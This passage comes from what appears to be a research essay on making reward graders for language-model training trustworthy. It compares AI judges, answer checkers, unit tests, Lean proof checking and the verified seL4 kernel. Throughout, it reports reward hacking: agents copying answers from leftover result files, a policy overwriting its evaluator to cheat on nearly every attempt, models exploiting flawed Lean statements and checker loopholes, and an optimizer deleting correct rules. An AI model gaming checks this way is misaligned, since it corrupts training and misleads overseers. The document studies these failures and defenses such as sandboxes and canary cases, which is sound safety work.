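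In another case, a faulty import program labeled some contracts compliant when reviewers had said they were not. The optimizer then deleted correct tax rules from a prompt to match the wrong labels. In a third case, AI agents found old result files in their workspace and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 contract tests, compared with 68.1 percent of them in a clean sandbox.

The parser failure is easy to fix. When a judge's reply contains no score, GRPO code can drop the whole group of answers, so the policy learns nothing from it. Assigning a middling score by default would instead reward any bad answer that garbles the judge's output.

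### What a small trusted base looks like

Operating-system researchers have shown how far people can reduce what they must take on trust. seL4 is a microkernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to memory and devices while drivers and other services run outside it. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C do only what a written specification allows, whatever the programs running on it do. A computer checked the proof, which is 200,000 lines long. The proof took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on general tools, while designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2.

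Verifying the kernel's C code also uncovered 144 defects that ordinary use had missed, many of them simple typos. Student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 before verification started in earnest.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts that must still be trusted, including about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hardware, and any device that writes to memory directly. A reviewer can concentrate on those parts. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, completed one for 64-bit ARM processors showing that the kernel stops a program from learning information without authorisation, though it doesn't cover leaks through timing.

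A proof can't show that the specification describes what users want. Klein and colleagues accept this but point out that their specification is a third the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so people can check it more easily.

seL4's developers could prove it correct function by function, stating what must be true before each function runs and what will be true afterwards. A judge's weights have no parts with conditions like these, so people can only test a judge the way the student projects tested seL4, by using it and seeing what breaks.

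Moving work out of a trusted component doesn't always reduce how much has to be trusted. Klein and colleagues moved decisions about memory allocation out of the kernel, but note that the code making those decisions still has to be trusted. Similarly, a developer who has one AI model write the rubric and another apply it has to trust both.

### Replacing the judge with a program

When a question has a short answer, a program can extract the policy's final answer, standardize its notation and compare it with a reference. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99 percent of the mathematics answers that such checkers accept are correct. But they accept only 86 to 93 percent of correct answers on average, and only 35 to 58 percent on general science questions. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives an example: these programs have trouble matching "3 hours" with "180 minutes".

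Youden's index can't exceed the share of right answers accepted, so the program's index on those science questions is at most 0.58, not far above the 0.50 of the lenient language-model judge tested on MATH-500. The program is still the safer reward because most of its errors are rejections of right answers, which a policy can't exploit by writing wrong ones.

A mathematics checker's verdicts can depend heavily on settings that few people look at. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested checkers on reference answers rewritten into forms that were equivalent by construction. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same rewrites, and that two configurations of one library disagreed on about half. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. A programmer can find that rule in the code and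 delete it, but nobody can do the same with a blind spot in a judge's weights.

Many developers have a model recheck the answers that the grading program rejects, to recover the correct ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5 percent of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and using a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck rejections improved the trained policy by 2.6 to 2.8 points. However, this puts a neural network back into the trusted base. A wrong answer that the program rejects now earns the reward if the small model accepts it, and the study doesn't report how often that happens.

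When unit tests err, they tend to accept wrong programs, because they run a program on only some of its possible inputs. Gupta and Joshi cite an attacker who, given repeated attempts, found a patch known to be wrong that passed the tests on 28.5 percent of sampled software-repair tasks. Having a language model write more tests does not reliably fix this. In the same study, tests that a model wrote to close the gaps were defective 61.9 percent of the time and rejected the correct patch.

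The policy must also be unable to alter the program that runs the tests. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi where policies could do so, early attempts to overwrite the evaluator failed and became rarer, but later attempts succeeded, most readily when honest solutions earned little reward. One policy, Phi-4-mini, eventually cheated on 99.9 percent of attempts and solved 1.2 percent of the problems. A few hundred training steps with little sign of cheating therefore don't show that a harness is safe. Blocking ways to cheat does help. In another study, it cut exploits by AI agents from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without reducing their success on the tasks.

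### Proof checkers

Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, comes closer to seL4's standard. Its kernel is a small program that checks every step, so a proof can be long, ugly or written by an untrusted model and still establish its theorem. The kernel checks the proof against a formal statement, though, and someone has to translate the original problem into that statement.

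*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used sets of Lean problems. Its automatic checks produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of these sets, which hold about 10,000 problems in total. Most findings are warnings that may be false alarms, and copies of a problem count more than once. The 398 findings that come with a machine-checked certificate, such as a counterexample, are more reliable.

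Some of the defects are easy to miss. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a formula with a subtraction can change its meaning. Another statement contained assumptions that contradict one another, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. A policy in training would earn full reward for exploiting that contradiction, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

Bugs in the software around the kernel can also let invalid proofs pass. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a command called "apply?" could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write proofs, relied on this bug. Another command, "native_decide", makes a proof depend on Lean's entire compiler, and known bugs there have allowed proofs of false statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend a fixed version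 of Lean, a short list of permitted axioms and the strictest available checking for any reward.

Automatic translation into Lean puts a model back into the trusted part of the pipeline. Gupta and Joshi cite a method that took the policy's most common answer to a question, translated the claim into Lean and rewarded it only if a proof succeeded. Policies trained this way did about as well as those trained on an answer key, averaging 35.40 against 35.56 across nine benchmarks for one model. But only 84.5 percent of the answers that passed were right, compared with 99 percent for ordinary mathematics checkers.

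When people control the statement being proved, a large amount of untrusted work can rest on a much smaller trusted base. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents prove security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which depend on about 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves, or one for every 250 lines of proof. An agent working under human guidance wrote the specifications, and Lean's kernel checked the proofs against the approved versions.

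### Making the judge answer first

Many questions have a short answer but no answer key. For these, developers can keep the judge but make it write its own answer first. In Zhou's test, this cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 71.9 to 1.2 percent.

In the purest version, the judge solves the question without seeing the policy's answer, and the policy earns a reward only if the two answers match. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, this check accepted about 1 percent of wrong answers and 97 percent of right ones on the full set of 1,319 grade-school problems. Its error rates hardly changed after the policy had trained against the ordinary judge. When Zhou used the check as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The policy's accuracy stayed about the same, much as it had with an answer key, so the check made the score more accurate but did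 not improve the model.

The wording of an answer can't sway a judge that never reads it. The judge's false positive rate can't exceed its error rate on the questions the policy got wrong. Developers can estimate that error rate without knowing what strange answers training will produce, as long as the questions stay the same.

In effect, the judge writes an answer key, so it needs to solve each question only once, however many answers the policy gives. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run had 12,519 prompts and about a million answers. A run of that size on questions with short answers would need 12,519 solutions, and people could check a sample of them before training began.

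The method depends on a judge that can do the task. In Zhou's best-of-16 programming test, having the judge commit to its own solution first cut the gap between its approval rate and the true pass rate from 38 to 23 points for Qwen3-8B, but widened it from 59 to 64 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose solutions were mostly wrong. A judge that can solve only 40 percent of the questions the policy gets wrong could still accept up to 60 percent of the wrong answers under the guarantee. Training could then teach the policy the judge's mistakes, though each would be tied to one question and harder to reuse on others than a stock phrase.

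Nor does the method extend to essays, because deciding whether two of them agree in substance takes another judge.

### Guardrails and calibrated scores

Wahi keeps the judge but lets simple rules overrule it. One AI model diagnoses a prompt's failures, another proposes an edit and a third reviews it, but none of them can apply the edit. Code first checks that the edit is small, leaves the output format intact and doesn't tell the model to read files. If the edit fails this check, it is rejected even if the reviewer approved it. If it passes, the system applies it, reruns the tests and reverts it if the pass rate on the training cases drops.

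Over about 50 rounds, these gates stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of them had passed both the code checks and the AI reviewer but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. The retest was therefore the most useful gate. On tasks with free-form answers, however, an AI judge decided what counted as a pass, so the guardrails limited the judge's power but it remained part of the trusted base.

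The system also includes *canary cases*, test questions whose expected answer no honest analysis could produce. An agent that gets one right has probably seen the answers. Canaries, isolated sandboxes and parsers that reject ambiguous output would work in reinforcement learning too, but the checks on edits would not, because an update to a policy's weights contains no text for a rule to scan.

Wahi found it hard to improve a judge by rewriting its rubric. Over four rounds of rewriting, the judge's exact agreement with reference ratings stayed between 42.6 and 46.3 percent, never higher than at the start. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9 percent, which is only three more matches among the 54 codebases than at the start. A model had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54.

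Agnihotri and Kapoor built a calibrated judge from a 27-billion-parameter model. Its score is an estimate of the probability that a solution is correct. The judge averages this probability over both orders of the options, then adjusts it with two numbers fitted to 1,024 labelled answers. It writes no text, so there is no free-form verdict to parse.

The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps with different rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, which began at 72.2 percent. Accuracy rose to 76.8 percent with the calibrated judge, 76.9 with an answer key and 72.8 with random rewards. It rose to 75.5 with a judge that used the same underlying model, read in the usual way with the same debiasing and fitting. The 1.3-point difference between the two judges could be chance, since its 95 percent interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1. Each result comes from one run, and the researchers' company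 built the calibrated judge.

The judge was also less well calibrated where calibration mattered most for training. On problems that the policy mostly failed, it gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17 percent were. On code, when it gave a probability above 0.9, it was right only about 74 percent of the time, probably because it read the programs without running them.

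There is a simple reason why adjusting the scores can't remove an exploit. The fitted adjustment is

r = σ(a · log(p/(1 − p)) + b)

where p is the judge's original probability, and a and b are the two fitted numbers. When a is positive, r rises whenever p does, so the answers in a GRPO group keep their order. A bad answer that outscored a good one before the adjustment still outscores it afterwards. Any improvement in ranking has to come from the network itself, and all of its weights stay in the trusted base.

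### Small checks or capable judges?

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle is to use the smallest mechanism that will do the job, but larger judges have mostly produced better training results. In the experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, for example, a judge with 120 billion parameters improved a policy that a 1.5-billion-parameter judge made worse.

Accuracy and a small trusted part conflict less than they seem to, because even a small neural network is too large to inspect. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge has about 170,000 parameters for every line of C in the seL4 kernel, so choosing it over a larger judge reduces accuracy without making inspection easier. It may still be the right choice because it costs less, or because the developer can run it privately and know that nobody has changed it.

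A short program is the better trusted grader when it can check the property developers care about, as with a numerical answer or a formal proof. The capable model can then remain untrusted, even if it writes millions of lines, because the program checks its work. If a question has a short answer but no answer key, a capable judge that solves it independently is the better choice, and developers need to test its ability on that kind of question. For everything else, the training evidence supports using the strongest judge developers can afford and regularly checking it on the current policy's answers, since size alone didn't stop Qwen2.5-72B from accepting empty replies.

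Developers who combine a program with a judge must decide which one can overrule the other. If both must accept an answer, as in Wahi's rule, a policy has to get past both, but right answers are lost whenever either one rejects them. This rule suits checks that rarely reject good work. Many of the rejections made by mathematics checkers are wrong, so letting a model overturn them suits those checkers better, provided that someone measures how often the model accepts wrong answers.

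### What is left for open-ended work

A program can check some parts of long reports, advice and essays, such as length, format or whether a quotation appears in its source. Moving those checks out of the judge reduces its influence in proportion to their weight. The sodium bicarbonate rubric has a total weight of 5.3, so if a program could check one criterion worth 1.0, the judge would still control 81 percent of the reward.

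Moving more of the grading from the judge to a program risks a different failure, in which the program checks something easier to satisfy than the quality developers want. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which models had to infer a general rule, but the checker tested only whether the rule gave the right labels. One trained model listed the labels instead of inferring a rule on up to 74 percent of the hard tasks. A program that looked for required phrases in medical advice would be just as easy to satisfy.

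The remaining errors are misjudgments of what matters most in an answer. One of Wahi's judges failed an agent for missing a stray semicolon, even though the agent had correctly flagged an illegal 36-month contract term. Another judge praised code as defensive even though it silently discarded every error. Wahi proposes mandatory limits, such as capping a program's robustness score at 2 out of 5 if it has a confirmed resource leak. Wahi has not tested these limits, and a model would still have to confirm the leak.

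Zhou suggests, as future work, extending the answer-first idea by having the judge commit to a rubric or set of tests before it reads the policy's answer. A rubric fixed in advance would stop a policy from inventing its own requirements in its answer, as the policies that fooled GPT-4.1 did. The judge would still have to decide whether the answer met each criterion.
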